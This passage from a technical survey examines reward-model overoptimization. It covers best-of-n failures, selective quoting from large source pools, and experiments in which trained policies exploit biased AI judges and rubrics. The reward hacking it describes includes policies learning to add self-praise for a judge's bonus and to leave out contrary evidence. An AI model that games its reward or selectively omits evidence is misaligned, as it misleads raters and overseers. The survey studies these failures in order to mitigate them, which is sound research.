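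Some of those failures were large. The program Starling ranked highest out of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a random one, and for another 7-billion-parameter model the loss was 17.1 points. With both models, accuracy fell from the first extra sample. Only one reward model, Eurus, showed a clear rise followed by a fall, with a peak at n = 2 and a loss of 5.9 points by n = 32. Its failure depended on which policy wrote the programs. Among programs by Llama 3 8B, those Eurus scored highest were 13 points better than average, but among programs by Claude 3 Haiku they were about 13 points worse. A safe n for one policy may therefore be unsafe for another.

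Both papers use the same version of Starling, a reward model. Its scores looked light-tailed on ordinary text, but selecting answers with it did worse than chance on programming tasks. The tasks and policies differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but a finding of light tails doesn't guarantee safety. Stronger optimization also lowered true quality in earlier experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are dependent there, since reward models seem to be light-tailed.

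In a more controlled test, Gui and colleagues had one language model write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 school-level problems, and had four reward models score them. When the reward models were given the question along with the answer, none showed a statistically supported decline. When they were given only the answer, Tulu 3 peaked at n = 4 on the competition problems and lost 6 points by n = 256. That decline was no longer statistically supported when they kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a placeholder, so the unusual format of the answer-only test probably contributed.

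These failures may be less rare at higher n or with weaker reward models. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) tested n up to 1,024 on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. The accuracy of best-of-n typically peaked and then fell as n increased, on the kinds of task where Gui and colleagues had found no failures.

None of this evidence measures human persuasive error. Kwa and colleagues examined the spread of scores but did not estimate how good each text really was. Gui and colleagues knew which answers were correct, but no human rated them. A reward model trained on human preferences may have learned some of people's persuasive error, but the data from Gui and colleagues can't separate that error from the reward model's own mistakes. The answers also quoted no sources, so a policy had no chance to leave out a failed trial.

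The closest thing to persuasive error in their data is the appearance of the high-scoring wrong programs. Compared with other wrong programs, they were about 13% longer, more likely to include explanatory prose, and slightly more likely to run without syntax errors. Gui and colleagues rightly don't claim that these features caused the high scores.

### Caps, softer selection and pessimism

The simplest remedy is to cap n. Gui and colleagues split the prompts in two and used the first half to check whether the top-ranked answers were worse than average. If so, they chose the n that worked best on that half; otherwise, they kept n at 32. On the other half, the caps raised correctness by 9.2 percentage points in the six failing combinations and by 0.85 points across all 65. The method needs a correctness label for every answer in the first half. For quoted evidence, experts would have to judge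 V for many answers to each question.

*Soft best-of-n* still draws n answers, but picks among them at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is zero, the scores have no effect, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Gui and colleagues tested a version that uses ranks instead of scores, and it did about as well as their cap. Khalaf and colleagues tested soft selection on 60,000 answers to one prompt, after reversing the relationship between score and quality among the highest-scoring answers. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5%, the best λ gave about 10% more true quality than ordinary best-of-n once n reached roughly 50.

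Their algorithm HedgeTune finds the best n or λ from a sample of answers with a score and a measure of true quality for each. Developers need to collect this sample only once, and Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger AI judge could supply the quality measures. That could work for reward-model error (E), but to correct for P, the judge would also have to see the evidence that the raters missed.

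Pessimistic selection is more cautious about high scores. Soft best-of-n makes the weight of an answer grow exponentially with its score, whereas a pessimistic rule makes it grow only linearly. Hsu and colleagues connect the two with a parameter α, which runs from just above 1 to 2, for scores between 0 and 1:

weight = [1 + (α − 1) × score/λ]^(1/(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, this becomes exponential weighting, now with a *smaller* λ meaning stronger selection. At α = 2, it is linear. With λ at 0.1, exponential weighting makes an answer that scores 1 about 148 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.5, while linear weighting makes it 1.8 times as likely. Linear weighting limits the damage from a badly overrated answer but loses much of the benefit when the scores are right. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, it avoided the later decline but stopped improving early.

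Best-of-Tails, their own method, sets α separately for each prompt, based on how closely the top scores cluster near the maximum. It is more pessimistic when many answers score close to that maximum. (They call this a heavy tail, which is different from heavy-tailed errors.) In their tests, it reached higher accuracy than the linear rule without the decline of best-of-n. It needs no quality labels to choose α for a new prompt, but developers must validate its other settings, and its estimate can be noisy with fewer than about 50 samples.

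Such a method probably can't detect persuasive error, because good evidence and selective quoting can produce the same scores. Gui and colleagues tried to predict which combinations would benefit from a cap using only the spread of the top scores. Their predictions were worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.355, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their measure based on labelled answers reached 0.983, and ordinary rank accuracy, which also needs labels, reached 0.972. They did not test Best-of-Tails itself, because their data lacked the normalized scores it requires.

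Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, are more optimistic about best-of-n. They evaluate a method by its win rate, the probability that a true judge would prefer its answer to a random answer from the starting policy. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal if the reward model agrees closely with that judge about ordinary pairs of answers. Too large an n can still do harm, so they add a variant that limits how far selection can favour answers that are rare under the starting policy. With suitable tuning, this variant's guarantee does not get worse as n grows. They also prove that an earlier pessimistic method can do arbitrarily worse than theirs on win rate.

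Checking their main condition requires comparisons by the true judge. If ordinary raters act as that judge for quoted evidence, the guarantee applies only to winning their approval, and P can still be just as large. The guarantee applies to V only if the comparisons come from experts who have seen the rest of the evidence.

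## How a larger pool of sources makes convincing quotes easier to find

A policy's answers can quote only what the evidence pool contains, however large n is. If it writes 64 answers that all quote the same three pages, the reward model selects mostly between wordings. The calculations so far held the spread of V and P across the policy's answers fixed. A larger pool can widen that spread by adding passages that make a weak answer look strong.

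### How pool size and sampling multiply

Suppose each answer draws on 10 passages that the policy picks at random from a pool of N. Across n answers, the average number of different passages it reads is:

N × [1 − (1 − 10/N)^n]

| Pool size | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 34 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 39 | 474 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 40 | 638 |

If each answer draws 10 passages at random from a pool of 100,000, 64 answers cover almost 64 times as much evidence as one. The extra answers would add no new evidence if the pool held only 10 passages. Real answers overlap more than random draws would, because similar queries return the same top results.

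### When almost any claim has a convincing quote

Suppose a random passage from the pool has a 20% chance of convincingly supporting a true claim and a 1% chance of convincingly supporting a false one. If the passages are independent, the chance that a pool of N contains at least one convincing passage is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is 0.2 for the true claim and 0.01 for the false one.

| Passages in the pool | True claim has a convincing quote | False claim has one | Warranted belief after seeing a quote | Chance of choosing the true answer |
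|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 95% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 15 | 96% | 14% | 87% | 91% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 61% | 68% |
| 500 | 100% | 99% | 50% | 50% |

The fourth column assumes that the rater initially thought the claim was equally likely to be true or false, and that the policy shows a convincing quote whenever the pool has one. A rater who mistakes the quote for a random passage will be 95% confident in every row. On average, that rater is overconfident by 5 percentage points with 10 passages, 34 with 100 and 45 with 500. This overconfidence is persuasive error, and it grows with the pool even though every quote is genuine.

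For the last column, a rater compares a true answer with a false one and prefers whichever has a convincing quote, choosing at random if both or neither do. A larger pool helps at first because even true claims often lack a convincing quote in a very small one. The benefit peaks at 15 passages. By 500, both answers nearly always have a convincing quote, so having one is almost no evidence that an answer is true.

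The same formula appears in research on selective reporting. In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, Komiyama and Maehara (2018) consider a researcher who tests a new algorithm on N datasets and reports only the best result. If the algorithm is no improvement, each result still passes a significance test at level α with probability α, so the researcher can report a false success with probability 1 − (1 − α)^N. At the usual α of 5%, this probability is 64% with 20 datasets and 99.4% with 100. At a stricter α of 0.5%, it rises more slowly but still reaches 39% with 100 datasets and 92% with 500.

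Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2019), in *Cheating with (Recursive) Models*, found similar growth in real data. They imagine an analyst who wants to link two quantities through a third. The analyst multiplies each quantity's real correlation with the third and presents the product as the correlation between the two. This product can reach 0.5 even if the true correlation is zero. With data from the World Health Organization, an analyst choosing among ten candidates for the third quantity could produce only a modest false correlation, but one choosing among hundreds could get close to 0.5.

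Their example links urban population to liver cancer deaths among men. The true correlation was 0.05, but a chain through coal consumption gave 0.43. A policy could make the same argument with two accurate quotes, one about cities and coal and another about coal and cancer. Longer chains can give higher values, up to 0.65 with two intermediate quantities and 0.88 with nine, if the pool contains suitable quantities.

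### Several sources, copies and rebuttals

Raters can recover much of the lost information by asking for several sources. In a pool of 100, a true claim has 20 convincing passages on average and a false one has 1. If raters require five, almost every true claim passes and only 0.3% of false ones do. But in a pool of 500, a false claim has five on average and 56% of false claims pass, so raters have to require more sources as the pool grows.

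In some settings, asking for more evidence doesn't help at all. Komiyama and Maehara prove that if a researcher can pick results from a pool more than twice the size of the report, a long enough report will look statistically significant even for a worthless algorithm. The best 20 of 40 results from a worthless algorithm average about 0.8 standard deviations above zero, and a 5% test requires an average of only 0.37. About half of the algorithm's results are above zero by luck, so the pool has enough of them to fill a report of any length. Likewise, asking for more quotes works only if convincing passages for false claims are scarce.

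The example also assumes that passages are independent, but web pages often copy one another. Suppose the 100 passages are really 10 originals with 10 versions each. The chance of finding a convincing quote for a false claim then falls from 63% to 10%. But copying also makes requiring several sources less effective, because one convincing original supplies ten convincing passages. The share of false claims with five convincing sources rises from 0.3% to 10%. Raters would need to trace quotes to their origins rather than only count websites.

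A search engine may also rank reliable pages first. If this reduces the rate of convincing passages for false claims from 1% to 0.1%, it takes 1,000 passages instead of 100 to have the same 63% chance of finding at least one. But the policy can offset some of this improvement because it writes the queries. Searching for "trial showing supplement improves memory" will find the favourable trial sooner than a neutral query would.

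The most serious objection is that a larger pool also contains better honest evidence. The example treats a quote as either convincing or not, but if raters can tell a large, careful trial from a small one, they may choose the true answer even when both answers have convincing quotes. Rebuttals in the pool help only if raters see them, as they would in a debate. Whether a larger pool helps therefore depends on how precisely raters can judge the best evidence for each side, and on whether they know how that evidence was selected.

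### When a rater can learn from the best of a known pool

Selected evidence can be more informative than random evidence. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees the highest of N results with one who sees a single result chosen at random. Each result is the truth plus independent noise, and the evaluator knows N and how the noise is distributed. Selection pushes the result up, but the evaluator can allow for that. Whether the highest result is more informative than a random one therefore depends on which is more spread out.

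With normal noise, the best result varies less than a single result does, because the top few of many results lie close together. The standard deviation is 1 for a single result and 0.43 for the best of 100, so a larger pool helps the evaluator. Exponential noise has a thicker upper tail, and the average gap between the best result and the next stays the same however large the pool is. The standard deviation then rises from 1 for a single result to 1.28 for the best of 100, so a larger pool hurts the evaluator.

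Di Tillio and colleagues give a general condition that determines whether a larger pool helps when a single result is reported. Let F be the cumulative distribution of the noise. A larger pool helps if log(−log F) is concave, as with normal or logistic noise, and harms if it is convex, as with exponential noise. If it is a straight line, as with the Gumbel distribution used to describe extreme values, the size of the pool makes no difference.

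They also show that as the pool grows indefinitely, the best result reveals the truth completely if the noise's hazard rate, f/(1 − F), has no upper limit, where f is the density and F is the cumulative distribution. Normal noise meets this condition, but with logistic noise the hazard rate is bounded, so the benefit of a larger pool levels off.

Suppose the memory supplement is equally likely to do nothing or to improve memory by one standard deviation of the noise in a trial. A rater who sees one random trial and uses a cutoff halfway between the two expected results is wrong 31% of the time. A rater who sees the best of 100 trials, knows this and raises the cutoff to account for it is wrong only 11% of the time. But a rater who mistakes the best of 100 for a random trial will accept the supplement almost every time, whether or not it works.

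A rater who knows the pool size only roughly may still be misled. If the rater allows for 100 trials but the policy had 1,000 to choose from, the rater accepts a useless supplement 73% of the time.

These gains also require the rater to see how large the effect was. If the quote reports only a "significant improvement" at the 5% level, 99.4% of useless supplements will have at least one such trial among 100. A rater who knows the pool size can then distrust the quote, but still can't tell which supplements work. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. If evidence comes in a fixed number of grades and the sender can show only K items, the correlation between the truth and the receiver's judgment goes to zero as the pool size N grows, because a large enough pool almost certainly contains K items of the top grade, whatever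 the truth.

Quoted prose is probably closer to the case with fixed grades. Raters can compare effect sizes, but they have no similar scale for paragraphs, many of which will seem equally convincing. Developers could make the evidence more informative by having the policy report the size and uncertainty of each result, along with the number of results it chose from.

### What people do when they know the pool size

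Farina and colleagues tested the theory on 414 students at Columbia and New York University. A sender saw an urn's colour, red or yellow, and the letters on N balls drawn from it. Red urns had 45% A balls and 10% D balls, and yellow urns had the reverse. The remaining balls in both were B and C. The sender showed up to K balls to a receiver, who estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more for higher estimates, and receivers earned more for accurate ones. Both knew N and K, and after each of the 30 rounds both saw the urn's colour and all the sender's balls.

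The table gives the correlation between the urn's colour and the receivers' estimates over the last 15 rounds.

| Balls the sender could show | N equal to K | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

With three balls, a pool of 10 was about as informative as a pool of 3, but a pool of 50 was much less informative. The decline with one ball was not statistically significant. Showing three balls instead of one helped a great deal in a pool of 10 but had no detectable benefit in a pool of 50. This fits the earlier calculation that raters must ask for more sources as the pool grows.

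Receivers became more sceptical when the pool was larger, but not sceptical enough. When a sender showed a single A, the average estimate was 82% if that was the sender's only ball and 64% if the sender had 50. When senders showed three balls, increasing the pool from 3 to 50 lowered estimates by 28 points for messages of the same quality. Given how senders actually behaved, it should have lowered them by 43 points.

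Raters of AI answers may do worse, because they usually don't know the pool size and rarely learn the correct answer afterwards. They also can't count on the restraint some senders showed. In the treatment with three balls and a pool of 50, 17% of senders tended not to show their best balls when the urn was yellow, although it cost them money. This helped keep the senders' messages more informative than the theory predicts for senders who care only about earnings. An ideal receiver could have achieved a correlation of 0.39, against a predicted 0.22. Selecting answers by approval doesn't create such restraint, so the lower figure may be the better guide.

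At the other extreme, a receiver makes no allowance for selection. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) models a receiver who averages the evidence on display, along with a fixed benchmark that has very little weight in the cases below. In the paper's example, each item has a value of 9 with probability 1/5 and 4 with probability 4/5, so the correct average is 5. The paper studies two opposed advocates, but the effect of a finite pool is easier to see with a single policy that shows its highest item. The receiver's estimate then averages 5 with one item in the pool, 8.5 with 10, and almost 9 with 100, and the error is smaller with a small pool only because the pool may not contain a 9.

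With two advocates, the effect of a large pool depends on the rules for presenting evidence. If each side can fill its whole space with whatever it chooses, one shows only 9s and the other only 4s, even though 9s are rare, and the receiver arrives at 6.5. If each item instead has its own fixed space, which stays empty when the advocate withholds the item, equal shares give the correct 5 in a large pool. A policy that picks quotes freely works under the first rule, but has no opponent.

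### What disclosing the searches would repair

A system could list its queries and the pages it read beside each answer. This would give raters some idea of the pool size, so they could discount the quotes. In the example with 500 passages, learning the pool size should lower a rater's confidence from 95% to 50%. That removes the overconfidence, but the rater still can't tell whether the claim is true.

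A count of supporting passages would help a rater more. True claims have about 100 convincing passages in a pool of 500, and false claims have about five. A rater who knew the count and the pool size could easily tell true claims from false ones, provided someone other than the policy counted the passages and removed duplicates.

Komiyama and Maehara propose a check that doesn't require knowing the pool size. An inspector draws fresh results at random and tests whether the published ones are better than chance would explain. They prefer this to a stricter significance test that allows for the worst possible selection. The stricter test needs an estimate of the pool size and rejects many genuine but modest improvements. They tried the inspector's check on 66 datasets, on most of which gradient boosting did better than logistic regression. A reporter could make logistic regression look better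 by choosing the datasets, but the inspector could detect the selection.

For quoted evidence, the inspector could be a separate program that reads 20 random passages from the pool. With the example's numbers, it would find at least two convincing passages for 93% of true claims and 1.7% of false ones, regardless of the pool's size. Drawing a random sample would be difficult because nobody has a list of every relevant passage on the web. The inspector would have to rely on neutral queries, and any bias in the search engine would affect its sample.

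A list of searches can also understate how much selection there was. With best-of-64 sampling from a pool of 1,000 passages, the winning answer might list 10 passages although the 64 answers together drew on 474. Even if the list included the searches behind the rejected answers, it would leave out what the policy learned in earlier training. A policy that has already learned which trial is favourable can search for it by name and list a single query.

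Disclosing unused contrary sources could also teach the policy to search narrowly. If raters dislike answers that list these sources, rewarding approval will favour policies that never open them. Developers could avoid this by showing the list to separate auditors instead of the raters who supply the training signal. But then the list would not correct the approval scores used in training.

Requiring a fixed number of quotes would achieve little, because a large pool makes that number easy to supply. In Farina and colleagues' experiment, senders with pools of 10 or 50 already filled at least 95% of the spaces they had. The researchers point out that shrinking the pool has mixed effects, since a larger pool can also help senders communicate the truth. In their theory, allowing more spaces always helps a receiver who can take in the extra evidence.

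### Experiments with AI systems

We found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that varies how many documents a policy can cite and measures how persuasive raters find its answers. The closest experiments change what the pool contains. For example, Menick and colleagues' comparison of Wikipedia with the wider web for GopherCite changes the kind of source as well as the number.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) reports a test in which each search returned 10 documents and the researchers varied how many were fabricated. AI agents that had only these results to go on accepted the false claim 88.1% of the time when one document was fabricated and at least 98.0% of the time when five or more were. However, the test did not vary the size of the pool, and it used fabricated documents rather than selective quotes and AI agents rather than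 human judges.

*DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, compares two versions of the same document collection, one with an extra document that directly states a false answer. Both versions keep two indirect routes to the true answer. Researchers could extend this design to test the effect of pool size by using pools of 10, 100 and 1,000 documents, where each pool contains the smaller ones and the mix of reliable and unreliable sources stays the same.

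The persuasion game in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) gives the persuader a numbered list of evidence about a court case. Researchers could also start from this game and lengthen the list. If the worked example is roughly right, raters in either test would choose true answers more often as the pool first grew, then less often as it grew further.

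## Experiments with a model in place of the human rater

Researchers have measured the effects of optimization strength in much more detail than the effects of pool size. Most used a second AI model as the rater, because people would take too long to judge the thousands of answers these experiments produce. The results mainly concern reward-model error (E) and apply to persuasive error (P) only under further conditions.

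### The gold-model experiment

In the founding experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI took a 6-billion-parameter reward model that the company had trained on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. They used this *gold* model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels. Finally, they optimized GPT-3 policies against one of the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

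The gold model stands in for the rater, so its score corresponds to V + P. The smaller model's score is S, and the difference between the two scores is E. With both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, S kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. This is *overoptimization*, which means pushing a proxy score so far that the quality it is meant to measure levels off or falls.

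Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the curves:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the method and the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how soon it starts to fall. If E were independent and normal, b would be zero and the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to the extremal effect, because an optimized policy writes answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

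They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well in tests up to n = 60,000. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails at very small distances, because its slope is infinite at zero.

The smooth curves are averages over many questions. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge". The highest-scoring of 100 described a tornado full of sharp debris, and the highest-scoring of 30,000 described a pothole. The gold model scored the pothole answer higher than the sponge (0.55 versus 0.48), so its scores can be wrong too.

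### Where the curves peak

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero:

d at the peak = a / (2b)

gain at the peak = a² / (4b)

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. The gain then peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, where it is 1 standard deviation of the gold score. By the KL formula, best-of-n reaches 4 nats at an n of about 147.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
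| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

The curve is nearly flat around its peak, so a developer who used 64 or 1,000 samples instead of 147 would lose very little and would need many ratings to detect the difference.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d, so:

d at the peak = e^(a/b − 1)

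gain at the peak = b × d

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats. The peak's position is sensitive to the coefficients because a/b is in an exponent. Raising a by 10% moves the peak to 11 nats. These coefficients are invented, so the two examples don't show that one method is better than the other.

### More samples and longer training

In best-of-n sampling, KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so even 60,000 samples produce a divergence of only about 10 nats. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples it. A developer using best-of-n would have to go from 1,000 samples to about 50 billion to quadruple it.

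If KL divergence grows with the square of the step count, d grows in proportion to it. The fitted curve then implies a simple rule for a run that is m times as long as the best one:

gain = peak gain × m × (1 − log m)

A run half as long as the best length gets 85% of the peak gain, one twice as long gets 61%, and one 2.7 times as long gets none. Stopping a little early is therefore safer than stopping late. This rule follows from two approximate fits, and Gao and colleagues did not test it separately.

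Reinforcement learning also used more KL divergence than best-of-n during both the rise and the fall of the gold score. This is because best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning changes a policy that earlier steps have already changed, and some of those changes are unrelated to the score.

For this reason, KL divergence can't show which of two methods optimized harder. WebGPT's reinforcement learning reached about 12 nats and best-of-64 reached 3.2, but the reinforcement learning may not have raised the approval score any more than best-of-64 did.

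The approval score is a better common measure. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against S, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between S and the gold score at first, but eventually reached a higher gold peak. They report visually similar results on WebGPT's task but give no details.

### Better reward models and KL penalties

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and were harder to overoptimize. In the best-of-n fits, both coefficients, *a* and *b*, changed smoothly with the reward model's size. In the reinforcement learning fits, *a* could be the same for every size, while *b* fell as the reward model grew.

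More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times left it unchanged.

A KL penalty did not help in the same way. It made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, much as stopping early would, but it did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. It did raise the reward model's score at a given divergence, so it widened the gap between S and the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

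### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also collect fresh ratings during training and retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their fitted curve. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, every round gains (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)), and the total is:

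R = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

Retraining for k rounds adds b × d × log k to the gain. At the distance where a single round would peak, two rounds give 1.7 times the gain of one, and four rounds give 2.4 times. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, since it would imply an unlimited gain. Retraining leaves the coefficient a unchanged, so it doesn't recover what the policy loses to ordinary random error.

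*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of retraining. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and the reward models 70 or 160 million. In each round, the gold model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps.

After a single round, the gold score dropped sharply to below its starting level when KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, reward models trained on new labels kept the score above that level even at high KL divergence. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and every variant Wolf and colleagues used still showed some overoptimization after four.

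Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Gao and colleagues' formula is based on a policy that continues from round to round, but in short steps. Wolf and colleagues trained past the peak in each round, which may explain the difference.

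For quoted evidence, retraining would reduce E but not P, because the new raters would still not know about the failed supplement trials.

### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one didn't exploit the reward model faster. It started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between S and the gold score.

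That comparison covers only two sizes of a model family from 2020. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models could not deliberately manipulate a reward model, and that their curves may not hold for models that can. This warning applies to a policy that can predict its rater.

### Training without a separate reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's comparisons, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, by training policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries with summaries written by people.

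All three methods overoptimized. As the researchers allowed more KL divergence, the policy's win rate rose at first and then fell. When the limit on KL divergence was loose, most policies did best after training on only a quarter of the data.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fit about equally well, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact shape of the curve.

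Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a small example. Suppose one person prefers answer A to answer B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated answer C. A policy that gives A half the time and B the other half fits these comparisons perfectly. A policy that always gives C fits them equally well, because the training objective depends only on how A compares with B. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can make a policy more likely to give answers that nobody has rated.

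The smallest policy overoptimized most in these experiments, while the 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained with IPO hardly overoptimized. In direct alignment, the policy's own probabilities serve as the reward model, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models overoptimize less, which would explain the apparent conflict with their result on policy size.

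Answer length explained only part of the overoptimization, which still occurred after a correction for length. Smaller policies relied on length more than larger ones did. A common check, how accurately a policy's implicit reward predicted preferences, was a poor guide to the quality of the policy's summaries.

### How comparisons limit useful optimization

In the theorem by Aouad and colleagues, the useful amount of KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, so doubling M raises it by about 0.69 nats. Doubling n in best-of-n sampling increases the KL divergence by about the same amount, so the largest useful n grows roughly in proportion to M.

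Their experiment resembles Gao and colleagues' but uses much larger models and up to 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 questions from a public collection of chatbot prompts. The team trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these labels. They then had each reward model score 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n selection reached at any n up to 8,192.

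For the smallest reward model, a linear fit in sqrt(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain, compared with 57% for a linear fit in M. The gain therefore grows very slowly with data, since sqrt(log M) rises from 2.5 to 3.6 as M goes from 600 to 300,000.

The exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness. A line in log M fit almost as well as sqrt(log M) for the smallest reward model, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. With exact labels, the data favoured sqrt(log M) for the two larger reward models. The pattern also held when the team replaced best-of-n with a calculation of what ideal reinforcement learning would produce, though they did not train any policies.

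### Long training against AI judges

By 2026, researchers were running longer experiments in which an AI judge checks each answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for that question. They usually compare this training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge. A gap between the two may only mean that the training judge is more lenient. But *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains that a constant bias can't make the stronger judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise.

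In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak training judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, and checked both against a panel of three frontier models. Every 25 training steps, they counted the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met but all three panel models rejected.

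With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training reward kept climbing after the panel's scores had levelled off. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept almost all of its improvement.

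Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave better answers under the weak judge, but the share of wrongly credited criteria grew by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes. This agrees with what Gao and colleagues found about policy size in older, smaller models.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited answers with claims they didn't contain, or treated a related topic as a match. About a sixth of the errors involved an answer that included the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualifier. An answer that leaves out the failed supplement trials has a similar fault, but a judge can catch it only if the rubric requires the answer to mention them.

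Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also tested the rubrics themselves. They had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained one, first with the rubric and then without it. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and nearly three times as long.

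The rubrics may explain much of this, since about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something. Writing a criterion that requires a clinical trial is much easier than listing every trial an answer should not leave out. This result is closer to persuasive error than the gold-model experiments are, because a judge that applies the rubric correctly still ranks worse answers higher. But AI models also gave the final verdict, and the team trained each policy only once.

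They also found a low-compute way to decide when to stop. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely the same policy was to write those answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood closely followed the panel's rubric scores and stopped improving at about the same time. The measure probably can't be used to detect a bad rubric, though, because its target is the answers written with the rubric.

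### When a judge has a known bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately biased an ordinary AI judge's score by adding 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a particular format, a blessing or self-praise. Because they knew when the bonus applied, they could track it separately from the judge's ordinary score while training a 4-billion-parameter policy.

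In six of eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the ordinary score levelled off or fell. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. In most of these runs, the rewarded feature then became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps. On HealthBench, the policy trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for the one trained without a bonus.

Exploitation began sooner when the favoured feature tended to occur in good answers early in training. In the instruction-following task, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and exploitation began at step 478, so the self-praise bonus would have looked harmless in a run of 400 steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature sooner when it appears alongside real success,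 though they have only six runs as evidence.

If answers that leave out contrary evidence are usually weak, a policy might likewise start to exploit such omissions late. Two runs showed no exploitation, and the team suspects that the rewarded features were too rare for the policy to find in time. Selective quoting is probably easier to find, because any answer that quotes one source leaves out others.

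### What must hold for persuasive error

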